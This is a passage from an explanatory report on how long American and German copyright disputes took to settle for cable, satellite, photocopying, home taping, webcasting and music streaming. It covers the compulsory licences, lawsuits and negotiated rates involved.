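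The owners had good reason to settle for a fee. They had no enforceable right under existing law, and the bill might have taken many more years if cable had stayed in dispute. Bargaining was also a practical problem, because one station's schedule contains programmes and music from dozens of owners. In *Copyright's Law of Dissemination*, Noti-Victor gives this as one of four reasons why the law sometimes replaces bargaining with set fees. Another, which also fits cable well, is to stop owners of large catalogues from shutting out a new kind of distributor.

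Litman counts eleven years of negotiation, from 1965 to 1976, mediated by the Copyright Office, the bar associations, committees of both houses, the FCC and the White House. It produced the longest provision in the Act, and in her view the least comprehensible. The provision was out of date before it took effect in 1978. The fees were set on the assumption that the FCC would go on limiting distant signals and pay channels, but a court struck down the limits on pay channels in 1977 and the Commission soon removed most of the rest. To compensate, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, which Congress had created to adjust the rates, raised them steeply. Copyright owners, broadcasters and cable operators all returned to Congress in the early 1980s, and several tentative deals failed, but the licence survived.

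### Satellite dishes and a licence with an expiry date

By the late 1970s, programmers were sending channels to cable systems by satellite, and anyone with a large enough dish could pick them up too. The FCC stopped requiring a licence for receive-only dishes in 1979, and rural households, many of which cable didn't reach, began to buy them. Programmers responded by scrambling their signals. HBO began scrambling full time in January 1986, and dish owners who had been watching it free had to pay.

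Companies that relayed ordinary broadcast stations by satellite wanted to scramble them and sell subscriptions, but the 1976 Act made this difficult. It exempted carriers that only supplied the channel and had no control over what passed through it, and a carrier that scrambled the signal lost that exemption. Such a carrier also could not count on the cable licence, which prohibited altering the signal. In 1988 a federal court in Georgia ruled that one satellite company did not qualify for the cable licence because a cable system had to be a facility located in a state, and an orbiting satellite was not. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1991, but in 1988 the only safe course was to negotiate with the owners of every programme.

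Television networks objected to satellite carriers for a different reason. A network gives each local station the exclusive right to show its programmes in that station's area. If a household in Iowa received the network from New York, the Iowa station lost a viewer and some of its advertising value. The compromise that the networks and satellite companies reached in July 1988 therefore aimed the new licence at rural homes that could not get a network over the air.

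Congress enacted the satellite licence on 16 November 1988, according to the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2013). It covered distant stations relayed to home dishes and, unlike the cable licence, was due to expire after six years.

Congress renewed it five times with a new expiry date, and Scherer (2020), in *Copyright Act and Communications Act Changes in 2019 Related to Television*, lists what changed at each renewal:

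- In 1994 satellite companies had to start proving that a household was eligible, and the licence grew to cover the small-dish services DirecTV and DISH.
- In 1999 Congress added a separate, permanent licence for carrying local stations into their own areas, free of royalties. A company that used it for one station in an area had to carry every local station that asked.
- In 2004 companies lost the right to sell distant network stations to new customers in places where they already offered the local one.
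- In 2010 DISH, which a court had barred from using the licence, got it back in exchange for carrying local stations in all 210 American television markets.
- In 2014 the changes mostly concerned which stations counted as local, and the licence ran to the end of 2019.

### How the expiry dates worked

A permanent licence continues if Congress does nothing, so whoever likes the current terms can refuse to negotiate. When the satellite licence was about to expire, satellite companies stood to lose their right to the programmes, and rural customers stood to lose channels and would complain to their representatives in Congress. The companies had to ask Congress to renew the licence, and broadcasters could ask for something in return. Most of the new conditions favoured local stations, but the free licence for local signals was a large gain for the satellite companies because it let them compete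 properly with cable.

The satellite licence's deadlines also let Congress correct the terms as technology changed. In 1988 satellites lacked the capacity to carry each town's local stations to its own viewers, but by 2019 DISH was doing so in every market. The cable licence had no deadline, and Litman describes a decade of failed attempts to repair it. This comparison suggests that deadlines help but doesn't prove it, because the cable provision was more complicated and had more parties to satisfy.

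The deadlines had drawbacks. Each one reopened the bargain, so the law was never settled for more than about six years at a time. They also did not ensure that Congress would agree on time. *The Satellite Home Viewer Extension and Reauthorization Act of 2004* (2004) moved the expiry date to the end of 2009, but Congress missed that date and needed several short extensions before it passed a new law in May 2010.

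By 2019 the licence mattered much less. The U.S. Copyright Office (2004) collected more than $500 million in satellite royalties between 1988 and early 2004, but Scherer found that annual receipts fell by 89% between 2014 and 2019. About 870,000 subscribers still received a station under the licence, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 116-354* (2019), out of roughly 27 million satellite households. The Copyright Office wanted to let the licence lapse and leave the matter to ordinary negotiation. Broadcasters and some rural groups agreed, because they thought cheap distant signals gave DirecTV a reason to keep leaving local stations out of 12 small markets.

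The committee chose to narrow the licence and make it permanent. The new licence covered only households in markets that lacked one of the four big networks, along with recreational vehicles and commercial trucks. To use it, a company generally had to offer local stations in all 210 markets. President Trump signed the change on 20 December 2019, eleven days before the old licence would have expired. By then the licence had been temporary for 31 years.

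### Carriage fees, where stations negotiate for themselves

Under the compulsory licences, cable and satellite operators pay the owners of programmes. In 1992 Congress gave local stations a separate right over their own signals. Every three years a commercial station can demand that operators carry it free, or give up that guarantee and negotiate a fee. If a station and an operator cannot agree a fee, the operator has to stop carrying the station.

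Federal law requires both sides to negotiate these prices in good faith, and the FCC hears complaints that one of them has not, but neither the FCC nor any tribunal sets the prices. If the two sides can't agree, the result can be a blackout, so each tries to judge how long the other can stand one. In October 2010 about 3 million Cablevision customers around New York lost Fox's stations for two weeks and missed the first two games of the World Series on them. In August 2013 Time Warner Cable customers in New York, Los Angeles and Dallas lost CBS for a month, until the two companies settled just before the football season.

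When talks began in 1993, the large cable operators refused to pay cash. They could do so because most households had only one cable company to choose from. Several networks instead accepted deals in which operators agreed to carry new cable channels owned by the networks' parent companies, and the networks shared the proceeds with their affiliated stations.

That changed once satellite and telephone companies were selling television too. A station that went dark on one service could tell its viewers to switch to another, so stations began to demand money. Scherer reports that fees across the industry rose from $0.21 billion in 2006 to $12.38 billion in 2019. Congress has since made small changes to the balance of power. In 2014 it barred separately owned stations in the same market from negotiating jointly, and in 2019 it let small operators negotiate jointly with large station groups.

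Carriage fees bring stations far more than the satellite licence brought programme owners, though the licence covered distant signals to a few rural homes, while the fees cover local stations almost everywhere. Separate negotiation works here partly because an operator needs consent from a limited number of station groups, not from every studio and composer. Separate negotiation has never produced one set of terms for the industry, and a new dispute can start whenever a contract expires.

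### The bargains compared

The table counts from when each service first became available to the public. Radio takes only 17 years if counted from 1924, Rosenblatt and Singer's start date, and cable about 15 if counted from the early 1960s, when it was growing into a commercial industry. With the table's start date, radio would take only 12 years if the 1932 formula were treated as the settlement, but those terms broke down within a decade.

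| Bargain | Start | First private deal | Industry-wide terms | Years from start to terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and songwriters | 1920 | 1923, first fees to ASCAP | 1941, end of the boycott | 21 |
| Cable and programme owners | 1948 | 1971, consensus agreement (a 1969 deal failed) | 1976, compulsory licence | 28 |
| Satellite and programme owners | 1979 | 1988, compromise with the networks | 1988, temporary licence; permanent in 2019 | 9 |
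| Carriage fees for local stations | 1992 | 1993, paid mostly in channel space | none | at least 34 |

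## How long did photocopying and home taping take?

American companies could buy a general photocopying licence 19 years after the Xerox machine appeared, though most didn't want one. Home taping took 26 years to settle, and the payment the music industry won applied to machines that hardly anyone bought. Radio stations and cable operators had used other people's work in public, so the owners knew whom to bill. Photocopiers and tape recorders let millions of people copy in offices, libraries and living rooms, where owners could neither see the copying nor charge for it. Owners therefore pursued libraries, large companies and the makers of recorders, which had some connection to the copying and could afford to pay.

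### A library refuses to pay two cents a page

By 1962 Xerox had shipped 10,000 of its first office copier, the 914. According to the Copyright Clearance Center, Xerox estimated in 1966 that Americans were making 14 billion copies a year. The National Library of Medicine, a federal library near Washington, was among the biggest users of photocopying for scientific articles. In 1957 it stopped lending volumes of journals to other libraries and began sending them free copies of single articles. By 1968 it was filling about 120,000 requests a year this way. About 12% of all its loan requests came from private or commercial organisations, particularly drug companies.

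Williams & Wilkins published 37 medical journals, some with only a few thousand subscribers. The National Library of Medicine invited the company to discuss the library's limits on copying. The company accepted the limits but asked for two cents a page. The library's director, Martin Cummings, thought the library could probably afford that. But smaller libraries could not, and he worried that the publisher might later want five or ten cents, according to the library's *NLM in '68* (2018). He made no deal, and Williams & Wilkins sued the government on 28 February 1968.

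The money at stake was small. The library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the publisher also accused, copied about 930,000 pages in 1970, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973). At two cents a page, it would have owed publishers a total of $18,600, about a fifth of what it spent on journals that year. A settlement was difficult because Williams & Wilkins could license only its own titles, while the NIH library subscribed to about 3,000. Other publishers would presumably have wanted the same terms, and no organisation existed to collect for them all.

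In February 1972 a trial commissioner sided with the publisher, which then offered the government a choice between an annual fee based on the pages it published and five cents for each page copied. Time's *Copying v. Copyright* reported that the government refused both. In November 1973 the full court ruled for the libraries by four votes to three. It would not count the royalties the publisher had missed as harm, because doing so assumed the publisher had a right to charge them. It also said it had no power to order a licensing system and would give science the benefit of the doubt until Congress acted.

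In February 1975 the Supreme Court divided four to four in *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States*, with Justice Blackmun taking no part, which left the ruling standing. The Court explained the result in a single sentence. Seven years of litigation had produced no payment, and no clear rule for anyone except these two libraries.

### A licence that few companies wanted

The 1976 Copyright Act exempted some library copying and listed copies for classroom use as a possible fair use. The arguments over photocopying had mostly concerned schools and libraries, and the Act left copying inside companies to the general fair use rule. Congressional committees advised publishers and users to set up a clearinghouse to give permission quickly and cheaply. The Association of American Publishers led this work, with help from authors, scientific societies and corporate librarians. The Copyright Clearance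 Center opened on 1 January 1978, the day the Act took effect.

Its founders knew about ASCAP's long trouble with antitrust law, so they let each publisher set its own price and showed the plan to the Justice Department first. Journals printed a fee on the first page of each article. For the *Journal of Catalysis* it was $2 at first and $3 from 1983. Companies counted their copies, reported them and paid. Many disliked the paperwork, and some feared that the reports would show competitors what they were researching.

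In 1983 the Center added an annual licence, which let a company make unlimited internal copies for one fee. The Center based the fee on a short survey of the company's copying, its number of employees and the publishers' prices. By January 1991 more than 100 corporations held this licence, including 11 major oil companies, as Leval found in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1992). About 400 users still paid by the copy. The two services together had taken in only about $27 million from 1978 to the end of 1989.

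In *Creating Solutions Together* (Wasoff, Seeley and Rich, 2020), the Center's lawyer, Bruce Rich, explains the slow start. Publishers were used to handling permissions themselves. Companies saw little risk in going without a licence, because nobody could watch their photocopiers and nobody was suing. Companies that refused a licence usually said that fair use protected them.

### How the licence helped to sell itself

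In 1985 six publishers of scientific journals, backed by the publishers' association, sued Texaco. The oil company employed 400 to 500 research scientists but reported few copies to the Center. Patry (1995), a law professor who had represented the publishers early in the case, writes in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.* that they hoped to persuade large companies to buy the annual licence.

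To save money, both sides agreed to try only the fair use question, using the files of one randomly chosen scientist, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering. The publishers chose eight items that he had copied whole from the *Journal of Catalysis*, three of which he had used in his research. Judge Pierre Leval ruled against Texaco in July 1992, and an appeals court agreed in October 1994. Stanford's file on the case dates the settlement to May 1995, when Texaco was asking the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. The terms were confidential, but the Copyright Clearance Center's *History of CCC and Relevance to the Texaco Case* mentions a "substantial settlement payment".

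The rulings depended partly on the Center's licence. Texaco argued, as the libraries had in 1973, that lost licence fees should not count as harm to the market for the articles, because otherwise any owner could prove harm by naming a price. The appeals court answered that such fees could count where owners already sold a licence that users could easily buy. It thought copying "less fair" when there was a "ready market or means to pay".

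That made the Center's existing customers evidence against Texaco. Each licence a cautious company bought helped to show that a market existed, which made it riskier for other companies to refuse one. A ruling against a company that had refused would then lead more companies to buy licences. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in his dissent that this reasoning was circular, because the market would not fully form until courts rejected fair use, and courts were relying on the market to reject it.

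Leval also relied on the licence to show that permission to copy had become easier to get. In 1973 a scientist might have needed three letters and hundreds of dollars' worth of effort to pay a two-dollar fee for copying one article, so a ruling against the libraries could have damaged medical research. By 1992 Texaco could simply buy a licence, so that concern no longer applied.

The licence was only one reason for the decision. Leval thought the other fair use factors already favoured the publishers, because Texaco was copying whole articles for commercial research. The appeals court found the evidence of lost subscriptions less convincing and relied more on the licence. But it said the chance to pay could not settle the question by itself, and declined to say how it would have ruled without a licence. Newman's opinion in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1994) also limited the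 decision to systematic copying by an institution, leaving aside copying by professors and independent scientists.

Sales grew a great deal after the ruling. The Center paid out $41.6 million in the year to June 1998 (Publishers Weekly, 1999), more than its two services had collected in their first twelve years. In fiscal 2013 it paid out $188.7 million (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2013). The ruling can't explain all of this growth, because the Center was also expanding into digital uses and had been growing every year before the case ended.

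Owners face pressure too. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement*, Roy Kaufman, who works for the Center, describes their position as "license or risk losing". An owner who offers no licence may find it harder to show that unpaid copying does any harm.

The effect was weaker outside business. Universities feared that publishers would use the Texaco ruling to make them license their photocopying, but Samuelson says this did not happen. When the Center tried to license federal agencies, the Justice Department looked into whether they needed licences. Moss (1999) advised in *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"* that government copying would often, but not always, be fair use.

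### Two attempts to agree on guidelines

While the 1976 Act was before Congress, teachers and publishers also tried to agree on what a school could copy for free. In June 1975 Representative Kastenmeier, whose House subcommittee was handling the bill, urged them to meet. Talks began that September, and by March 1976 a committee of educational organisations, the Authors League and the Association of American Publishers had written guidelines. These let a teacher who had no time to ask permission hand out copies of a complete article of under 2,500 words, or an extract of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever was less. A teacher could do this up to nine times per course each term. The House committee printed the guidelines in its report on the bill. University professors and law schools objected that the limits were too strict for higher education.

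The guidelines were written as a minimum, and copying beyond them could still be fair use, but in practice publishers treated them as a limit. In December 1982 nine publishers sued New York University, eight of its teachers and a nearby copy shop. The university settled four months later by adopting a policy on classroom photocopying, according to College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline*, and the policy was based on the guidelines. In 1991 a federal judge used the guidelines in ruling against the Kinko's copy-shop chain, which sold students packets of book extracts. Kinko's then paid $1.9 million to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kinko's Settles Copyright Suit Brought by Publishers* (1991).

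In September 1994 the Clinton administration convened the Conference on Fair Use to write similar guidelines for digital copying in schools and libraries. About 100 organisations eventually took part. They produced drafts on digital images, distance learning and multimedia projects, but none won general support. The group on electronic reserves, the readings that libraries put online for students, could not agree on a draft. The group on interlibrary lending decided it was too early to write one. The conference ended in 1998 without agreed guidelines.

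Several things differed between the two attempts:

- In 1976 the talks had a deadline, because Congress was about to pass the Act. No bill depended on the Conference.
- The 1976 talks on print had three signatories and dealt with a machine that people had used for 17 years. The Conference had to get agreement from far more organisations on technologies that were still changing.
- Teachers in 1976 did not know how courts would treat classroom copying. By 1994 librarians had seen a "minimum" turn into a limit, and many thought the flexible fair use rule would serve them better.

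The deadline and what people stood to lose by walking away probably mattered most. Librarians who rejected the Conference's drafts kept the rights they already had, whereas teachers who walked out in 1975 risked an Act that was worse for them. A parallel group on audiovisual material had the same deadline but missed it, and guidelines on taping television programmes for classes came only in 1981.

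### Video recorders and blank cassettes

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the next year. Rosenblatt and Singer date the suit to 1978, but the trial court was already issuing rulings in 1977. The studios lost at trial in 1979 and won on appeal in 1981. Members of Congress proposed bills to exempt home taping or to license it for a fee, but Samuelson says Congress preferred to wait for the Supreme Court. In January 1984 the Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that recording a broadcast to watch later was fair use, and that Sony could therefore sell a machine whose main purpose was lawful.

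The ruling ended the case without an agreement, and the studios got no payment from recorder makers. They soon had less reason to want an agreement, because by the late 1980s Americans were spending more on renting and buying videocassettes than on cinema tickets.

Record labels had objected to home cassette recorders since 1967. A federal study in about 1980 found that a fifth of Americans taped music at home. Bills in 1982 would have legalised home taping in return for a royalty of up to 25% of a recorder's wholesale price and a levy on blank tapes. A levy is a fee that a manufacturer or importer pays on each machine or tape and usually passes on to the buyer. The tape levy would have raised the price of a good 90-minute cassette by about 30%. The electronics industry opposed the bills, and they failed. The 1984 ruling then made it harder for the labels to threaten recorder makers with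 a lawsuit.

### Digital tape and the 1992 levy

In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which could copy a compact disc almost perfectly. Record labels threatened to sue anyone who sold the recorders in the United States. They first proposed a chip that would stop the recorders from copying specially marked music, but government testers found in 1988 that it could spoil the sound and was easy to bypass. In 1989 labels and manufacturers agreed on a different system, which let people copy an original disc but blocked copies of those copies.

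That deal included no royalty and left out songwriters and music publishers. When Sony began selling the recorders in America in 1990, the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued. They settled in 1991, after manufacturers agreed to support a levy, and the industries took the compromise to Congress.

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in October 1992. It required manufacturers and importers to pay 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank digital media. Record companies and performers shared two-thirds of the money, and songwriters and publishers shared the rest. In return, the Act barred copyright suits against consumers for non-commercial music taping, on ordinary cassettes as well as digital ones.

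The bargain over digital audio tape took five years, while cassettes had gone 26 years without one. Manufacturers had more to lose with digital tape, because the threat of lawsuits was keeping it out of their largest market. Sony had also bought CBS Records in 1988, so it had interests on both sides of the dispute. The levy fell on a few companies and was too small for buyers to notice.

The levy earned little, because few consumers bought digital tape recorders. People were soon copying music on computers instead, and the levy did not cover hard drives because the computer industry had lobbied successfully to keep them out of the Act. In 1999 an appeals court held that Diamond Multimedia's portable MP3 player was not subject to the levy either.

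### Germany's earlier levy

Germany's Copyright Act of September 1965 allowed people to record music at home and gave copyright owners up to 5% of what manufacturers earned from selling recorders. Music cassettes reached the mass market a year later.

In 1955 Germany's highest civil court ruled that home taping needed permission from GEMA, the country's counterpart to ASCAP, but GEMA couldn't enforce the ruling without finding out who was taping. In 1964 the same court refused to make dealers collect the names of people who bought recorders, but it suggested that manufacturers might have to pay. The 1965 law made them pay. American labels had no ruling that home taping was illegal, so manufacturers there had little reason to accept a levy.

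The German levy did not cover blank tapes or photocopiers until 1985, seven years after the American Center opened. From 2008, the German parliament replaced the levy's fixed rates with rates that the industries negotiate.

### Durations on the three clocks

The count for photocopying in classes is 37 years, one more than the published figure, and ends with a 1996 appeals ruling against a Michigan copy shop that sold course packets. For cassettes, the table ends with the 1992 Act because it was the first law to protect people who taped music at home. The published figure of 18 years is based on a 1984 ruling.

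| Dispute | Start | Launch to industry-wide terms | Launch to legal quiet | Lawsuit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopying in US companies | 1959 | 19 years, to the Center's first licence; 24, to the annual one | 36 years | 10 years (Texaco) |
| Photocopying for US classes | 1959 | 17 years, to the guidelines | 37 years | 4 months (New York University) |
| Photocopying by US research libraries | 1959 | none for payment | 17 years, to the 1976 Act | none; final ruling after 7 years |
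| Video recorders, US | 1975 | none | 9 years | none; final ruling after 7 years |
| Music cassettes, US | 1966 | 26 years, with no payment | 26 years | no major lawsuit |
| Digital audio tape, US | 1987 | 5 years | 12 years, to the MP3 player ruling | 1 year (Cahn) |
| Tape recorders, Germany | early 1950s | under 15 years | over 50 years | at least 10 years, from the 1955 ruling to the levy |

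## How long did webcasting, music streaming and upload sites take?

Webcasters, which run radio-style stations over the internet, reached broad agreement with record labels 11 years after Congress created a licence for them. Rhapsody, an early on-demand streaming service, had licences from every major label seven months after it launched, but songwriters waited 17 years for a licensing system built to find and pay them. Online services were easier to pursue than home tapers, because a service has an address and can log every play. The disputes were about how much each play was worth and, for sites like YouTube, whether the company owed anything for files its users had uploaded.

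### A licence without a price

In 1995 Congress gave the owners of recordings a performance right in digital transmissions, and in 1998 it specified how that right applied to internet radio. Stations whose listeners couldn't pick the songs could use a compulsory licence, while services that let them pick had to negotiate with each owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Royalty Rates for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings*, a briefing for members of Congress, follows the dispute over the licence up to January 2010.

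The hard part was agreeing on a price. If the two sides could not, arbitrators had to work out what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. During those years, the labels' trade association licensed some webcasters while it sued Napster. Gary Greenstein, then one of its lawyers, recalls in the panel discussion *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025) that the early deals set precedents for the first arbitration.

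The arbitrators recommended rates in February 2002. Small webcasters objected, and the Librarian of Congress, who had the final say, lowered the rates. Congress then passed the Small Webcaster Settlement Act, which let qualifying stations pay a share of their revenue or expenses instead of a fee per song per listener. The Act also barred anyone from using those terms as evidence in later rate cases. Both the Librarian's rates and the small webcasters' terms ran out at the end of 2005.

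### The 2007 rates

In 2004 Congress replaced the arbitration panels with the three standing judges of the Copyright Royalty Board. The case over rates for 2006 to 2010 began in February 2005, and the judges announced their decision on 9 March 2007, more than a year into the period it covered. They set a fee per play (one song heard by one listener) that rose from $0.0008 for 2006 to $0.0019 for 2010, with a minimum of $500 a year for each station or channel.

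The judges based the rates on the prices that on-demand services had negotiated with labels, adjusted for the difference between those services and webcasting. Broadcasters and small webcasters wanted them to consider what stations paid songwriters instead, but the judges refused. They also refused to let small webcasters keep paying a percentage of revenue. In their view the law required a market price, and they said they "cannot guarantee a profitable business to every market entrant".

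Small stations were frightened because the Board's rates could take all their revenue. Suppose a station had 1,000 listeners at every hour of the day, played 15 songs an hour and earned $250,000 a year. It would owe $25,000 at 10% of revenue, but about $250,000 at the Board's 2010 rate. The fee also grew with the audience, whether or not advertising did.

The per-channel minimum fee also worried larger services. Pandora built a separate station for each listener's taste, and it was unclear whether each station counted as a channel.

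The Board denied a rehearing in April 2007, and webcasters and National Public Radio went to a federal appeals court. On 26 June many internet stations stopped their music for a "Day of Silence" to get listeners to complain to Congress. Members had already introduced the Internet Radio Equality Act in both houses, which would have replaced the Board's rates, but neither bill passed. On 11 July the court refused to suspend the rates while it heard the appeal, and they took effect four days later.

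### How a ruling turned into a set of agreements

SoundExchange, which collects these royalties for labels and performers, started negotiating soon after the decision, partly because a House subcommittee asked it to. In May 2007 it offered webcasters earning less than $1.25 million a year the old percentage terms until 2010. Critics said the revenue limit would penalize any station that grew, and only a little over 20 webcasters accepted. SoundExchange also agreed to cap minimum fees at $50,000 a year for several of the largest webcasters. In return, they promised to report all the songs they played and agreed to a joint committee on listeners who recorded the streams. Neither deal changed the Board's per-play rates for the big internet-only services.

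SoundExchange's 2007 offer of a private deal covered only its own members' recordings, and the Board's rates applied to everyone else's. The Webcaster Settlement Act of 2008 made any agreement SoundExchange signed binding on all owners of recordings, in place of the Board's rates, but did not require SoundExchange to agree to anything. Congress passed the Act within five days of its introduction, and the President signed it on 16 October.

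Two other clauses made compromise safer. Nobody could cite an agreement in a later rate case unless both sides consented, so SoundExchange could give a struggling company a discount without lowering the price for the next five years. Agreements could also run to the end of 2015, which let the companies that signed them avoid the next case.

The power to make these deals expired on 15 February 2009. Public radio settled in January, paying $1.85 million for about 450 stations for 2005 to 2010, and National Public Radio dropped its appeal. Broadcasters that streamed their AM and FM programmes settled on the last day, as did a group of small webcasters. Pandora and the other big internet-only services missed the deadline. SoundExchange told Congress that the talks were going well, and Congress passed a second Act that allowed deals for another 30 days from 1 July.

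The internet-only webcasters signed their agreement on 7 July 2009. Three days later the appeals court upheld almost all of the Board's decision and sent back only the minimum fee, which it thought could cost some services hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The parties soon settled that too, with the $50,000 cap.

| Fee per play for | Board's 2007 ruling | Broadcasters' deal, February 2009 | Large internet-only webcasters' deal, July 2009 |
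|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $0.0008 | $0.0008 | $0.00080 |
| 2007 | $0.0011 | $0.0011 | $0.00084 |
| 2008 | $0.0014 | $0.0014 | $0.00088 |
| 2009 | $0.0018 | $0.0015 | $0.00093 |
| 2010 | $0.0019 | $0.0016 | $0.00097 |

Internet-only companies with more than $1.25 million in revenue paid the greater of the fee in the last column and 25% of their revenue. In Broadcast Law Blog's *Pureplay Webcasters and SoundExchange Enter Into Deal Under Webcaster Settlement Act* (2009), the lawyer who represented them called the rates "substantially lower" than the Board's. He had an interest in praising the deal, but the figures support his description.

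Internet-only companies got nearly half off, while broadcasters got about a sixth off for 2009 and 2010 and nothing off for earlier years. The difference suggests that the risk of closures helped drive the talks. High streaming fees might have made broadcasters stop streaming but wouldn't have closed them, because their main business was over the air, where they owed labels nothing. Internet-only companies had no other business. SoundExchange had won its case, but a webcaster that shut down would pay it nothing, and Congress had two bills before it and might overturn the ruling. The webcasters had even more reason to settle, since they already owed the Board's rates back to 2006 and courts rarely overrule an agency on prices.

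In the 19 months before the first Act, the ruling alone produced only the small-webcaster offer and the cap on minimum fees. The first general deal came three months after the Act. Deadlines also seem to have mattered, since two of the three deals under the first Act came on the last day of its window. SoundExchange announced four more the day after the second window closed, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *SoundExchange Announces 4 More Settlements Under Webcaster Settlement Act* (2009).

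### The same bargain every five years

The Board's rates last five years, so the parties have to bargain again each time. The law gives them three months to settle before the case gets under way, and they can still settle afterwards. The case for 2011 to 2015 opened in January 2009, before the parties had made most of their deals for the previous period.

The ban on citing the 2009 deals later caused an argument in the case for 2016 to 2020, whose parties included iHeart, Pandora and the broadcasters' association. The judges had to ask the head of the Copyright Office how far the ban reached, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Memorandum Opinion on Novel Material Questions of Law*. The judges ended the case with a ruling.

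The broadcasters settled early on rates for 2026 to 2030. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) sets their rate at $0.0028 a play in 2026, rising to $0.0032 in 2030. No party objected, and the judges described adopting the deal as "principally a ministerial function". In March 2026 the Board also announced rates for college stations, some public radio stations and a large Christian broadcaster. A committee of religious broadcasters had filed its own settlement in November 2025.

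Sirius XM and its subsidiary Pandora did not settle, and their part of the case ran late. In its *Public Notice and Order 58 Regarding Issuance of Initial Determination* (2025), the Copyright Royalty Board attributes the delay to the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and to a new interim chief judge needing time to read the record. The judges heard more closing arguments in February 2026, six weeks after the new rates should have started. Webcasters kept paying the 2025 rates and would correct the difference later, according to SoundExchange's *2026 Commercial Webcaster Memo* (2025). Webcasters can therefore keep playing music while the rates are in dispute, which makes a long dispute easier for both sides to bear.

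The parties to this bargain keep reaching settlements, but only partial ones. Stations that stream as a sideline tend to agree on a price, while a company like Pandora, whose profitability depends largely on that price, has more reason to litigate.

### On-demand streaming and the record labels

Services that let listeners choose a song had no compulsory licence for recordings, so a label could keep its music off them entirely. Even so, Rosenblatt and Singer date the first licensed services with large catalogues to 2001, only two years after Napster appeared.

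Two of them, pressplay and MusicNet, were joint ventures of the labels. Each carried music only from the labels that took part, and neither did well. The third was Rhapsody, which the start-up Listen.com opened in December 2001 with music from several independent labels and the classical label Naxos. EMI signed in January 2002, and Universal, the last of the five major labels, signed in July.

All five major labels had invested in Listen.com, the company behind Rhapsody, in February 2000, so Rhapsody was bargaining with its own investors. Spotify, which offered free listening paid for by advertising, took longer. It opened in Europe in 2008 but did not reach the United States until July 2011, after long talks with the labels.

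The labels' side was still simple for three reasons. Five companies owned most of the recordings that people wanted. A service couldn't open without their consent, so both sides had to finish negotiating first. Each label also delivered its own recordings to the service, so the service knew whom to pay.

### Why songwriters waited longer

A compulsory licence, descended from the one Congress wrote for piano rolls in 1909, covered songwriters' work. It gave them a right to be paid but no power to delay a launch. The licence applied to one song at a time, so a service with a million songs needed a million licences, or at least had to file a million notices.

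For CDs and downloads, record labels got permission for the songs and paid the publishers. But they gave streaming services recordings without saying who had written the songs. One track might have several writers with different publishers who had not yet agreed on their shares. The Harry Fox Agency, a licensing business then owned by the publishers' trade association, matched recordings to songs as well as it could, using a database built up in the era of records and CDs. By the late 2010s, record companies were releasing tens of thousands of tracks a day, about as many as they had released in a whole year when CDs dominated.

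Publishers, labels and streaming companies agreed on a rate for songwriters before the paperwork was settled. In September 2008, seven years after the first services opened, they agreed that songwriters should get 10.5% of a service's revenue, minus what the service already paid for performing the same songs. The agreement didn't help songwriters whom the services couldn't find.

Congress had considered a remedy in 2006, the Section 115 Reform Act, which would have given each service one blanket licence for all songs and named agents to collect and share out the money. The groups involved could not agree on the details, and the bill died. Rosenblatt and Singer think nobody felt much urgency, because CDs and downloads each brought in more money than streaming until the mid-2010s.

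After lawsuits over unpaid royalties began, Spotify reached a $30 million settlement with the publishers' association in 2016. Many publishers joined, but others refused and filed their own suits, some as class actions. The Copyright Office had described the licensing system as "administratively daunting—if not Sisyphean".

In 2018 the two sides' trade associations took a compromise to Congress, the Music Modernization Act, which was much like the 2006 bill. Services got a blanket licence, so they no longer had to clear each track. Songwriters and publishers got control of a new body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which matches recordings to songs and distributes the royalties. The services pay for the collective, which opened in early 2021.

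Compulsory licences need not be slow. Webcasters also used one, and they had general rates four years after Congress created it, because a single payment covered every recording and SoundExchange collected the money. The songwriters' licence lacked both features until 2018. Services had to reach an early agreement on recordings because the labels could refuse, but the songwriters' weaker position let services open first and settle the details later.

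### Recent quarrels over songwriters' rates

The Copyright Royalty Board also sets the songwriters' streaming rate for five years at a time. When the round for 2023 to 2027 opened in 2021, the case over the previous period was still unresolved. Spotify and Pandora proposed a headline rate of 10.5% of revenue, while the publishers and songwriters asked for 20%. Ten months later the two sides settled on 15.1%, rising in steps to 15.35%, close to the 15.25% midpoint of their opening bids. This account of the round comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026).

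The settlement included lower rates for bundles that combine music with another product. Spotify later added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its Premium subscriptions and reported them as bundles, which reduced what it owed songwriters. The Mechanical Licensing Collective sued Spotify in May 2024. A judge ruled in January 2025 that Premium counted as a bundle, and in September 2026 she refused to let the Collective appeal before the rest of the case was over. The suit continues because the Collective now argues that Spotify overvalued the audiobooks, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026).

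In October 2026 the parties filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 15.35% rate, and Amazon wants 13.4%. The publishers and songwriters want the greatest of four amounts, which include 20% of revenue and 40% of what a service pays the record labels. David Israelite, who heads the publishers' association, points out that labels negotiate in a free market. This does give labels more bargaining power, since they can withdraw their music and a publisher relying on the compulsory licence can't.

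In 2021, most services were almost ten percentage points below the publishers' 20%, and now four of the five are less than five points below it. The smaller gap makes another settlement more likely, though the dispute over bundles may prevent one.

### From Napster to the iTunes store

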